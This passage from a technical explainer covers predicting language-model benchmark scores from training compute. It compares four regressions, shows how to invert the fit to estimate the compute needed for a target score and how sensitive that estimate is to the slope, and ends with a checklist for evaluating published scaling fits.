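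Comparing ranges requires knowing what share of models each one covers. At 10^25 FLOP, the same scatter gives a range of 31% to 62% for the middle 80% of models and 25% to 70% for the middle 95%.

None of these ranges allows for choosing the wrong regression. Mertens and colleagues published four sets of coefficients, and each gives its own prediction for a Meta model of the last period:

| Models in the regression | Slope | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
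|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.789 | 28% | 46% | 65.5% | 81% |
| 122 from major developers | 0.885 | 27% | 47% | 68% | 84% |
| Major developers, 61 with less compute | 1.096 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Major developers, 61 with more compute | 0.467 | 35% | 46% | 57% | 68% |

The four predictions differ by at most about four points at 10^25 FLOP, so the choice of regression hardly matters there, but they differ by up to 22 points at 10^27 FLOP. The last row deserves the most weight at 10^27 FLOP because it is based on the largest models, although the compute figures for those models are also the least certain.

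### From a target score to the compute needed

A developer may want to know how much compute a target score requires. Solving the formula for compute gives

log10 C = (ln(p / (1 − p)) + 19.873) / 0.789

Suppose the target is a raw score of 73%. The corrected score is (0.73 − 0.1)/0.9, or 70%, with log-odds of 0.847. Then log10 C is 20.72/0.789, or 26.26, so C is about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Entering the raw 73% instead would give 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, about 50% too high.

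A small error in the slope becomes a large error in the compute estimate. At 10^24 FLOP the predicted log-odds are −0.937, and they must rise by 1.784 to reach the target score. Dividing 1.784 by the slope gives the number of tenfold increases in compute needed, so an error in the slope changes the exponent of the compute estimate.

| Slope | Tenfold increases needed from 10^24 FLOP | Compute needed (FLOP) |
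|---|---|---|
| 0.41 (low end of the 95% range) | 4.3 | 2 × 10^28 |
| 0.71 (10% lower) | 2.5 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| 0.79 (the estimate) | 2.3 | 1.8 × 10^26 |
| 0.87 (10% higher) | 2.1 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 1.17 (high end of the 95% range) | 1.5 | 3 × 10^25 |

A slope that is 10% lower raises the compute needed by a factor of 1.8. Between the two ends of the slope's 95% range, the compute needed differs by a factor of about 600. The same range of slopes gives predicted scores of 47% to 80% at 10^26 FLOP. This spread looks much smaller because scores must fall between 0% and 100%, while compute has no upper limit.

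The constant has to change along with the slope. Using a slope of 0.71 but leaving the constant at 19.873 gives about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP, hundreds of times too much.

The four regressions also give different values for the target. The one for the 61 smaller models from major developers gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the one for the 61 larger models gives 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 25 times as much.

Because models scatter around the curve, 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP gives an even chance of reaching the target. For a 90% chance, the developer needs enough compute to make up for a model at the 10th percentile, which is √41 (about 6.4) times as much, or 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

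Swapping the axes and fitting compute against score shows how much compute the existing models with a given score typically used, not how much a typical model would need to reach that score. Many of those existing models did unusually well for their compute. In a fit on compute alone, swapping the axes makes the line steeper by a factor of 1/R². With a slope of 0.8 and an R² of 0.5, the swapped line rises by 1.6 per tenfold increase in compute, so a gain of 1.784 would seem to need 13 times the compute instead of 170 times.

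The predicted score also depends on whether the curve describes average or top models. The upper-quantile curve of Zhang and colleagues reaches a raw score of 56.3% at 10^24 FLOP. A typical Meta model would need 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 18 times as much, to reach the same score.

### A checklist for someone else's fit

1. What are the units? Enter the compute of a model with a known score and see whether the formula gives a sensible result. The curve that Mertens and colleagues print for MATH Level 5 has a slope of 0.5305669 and a constant of −8.300407. With compute in single FLOP, it gives almost 100% even at 10^20 FLOP. In units of 10^18 FLOP, it reaches 50% at a plausible 6.2 × 10^24. Some curves, such as those of Pimpale and colleagues, use scaled compute, so a forecaster has to convert a new model's compute in the same way before using them.

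2. Are the scores raw or chance-corrected, and how did the testers get them? According to Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization*, the leaderboard corrects each of MUSR's three subtasks with its own guessing rate and then averages the results, so no single formula recovers the raw average. It also sets scores below chance to zero, so those can't be recovered either. The prompts matter as well. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports MMLU-Pro scores from prompts with five examples and written-out reasoning, but MMLU scores from prompts with five examples and no reasoning. Two "5-shot" scores are therefore not necessarily comparable.

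3. What range of compute does the fit cover? Count the models near the planned compute, and check whether their compute figures are published or estimated.

4. Does the curve describe average models or the best ones? At 10^24 FLOP on MMLU-Pro, the two differ by about 20 points.

5. How many separate base models are there? If a study reports only the number of rows, its margins of error are probably too small.

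6. Has anyone tested the fit on later models? Look for new base models in the test, and for models with more compute than any in the fit.

7. How much better is the fit than a baseline without compute? The baseline can be a constant score, the release date or the last record. If a study reports only R², the forecaster can't tell whether compute would have improved the prediction of a new model's score.
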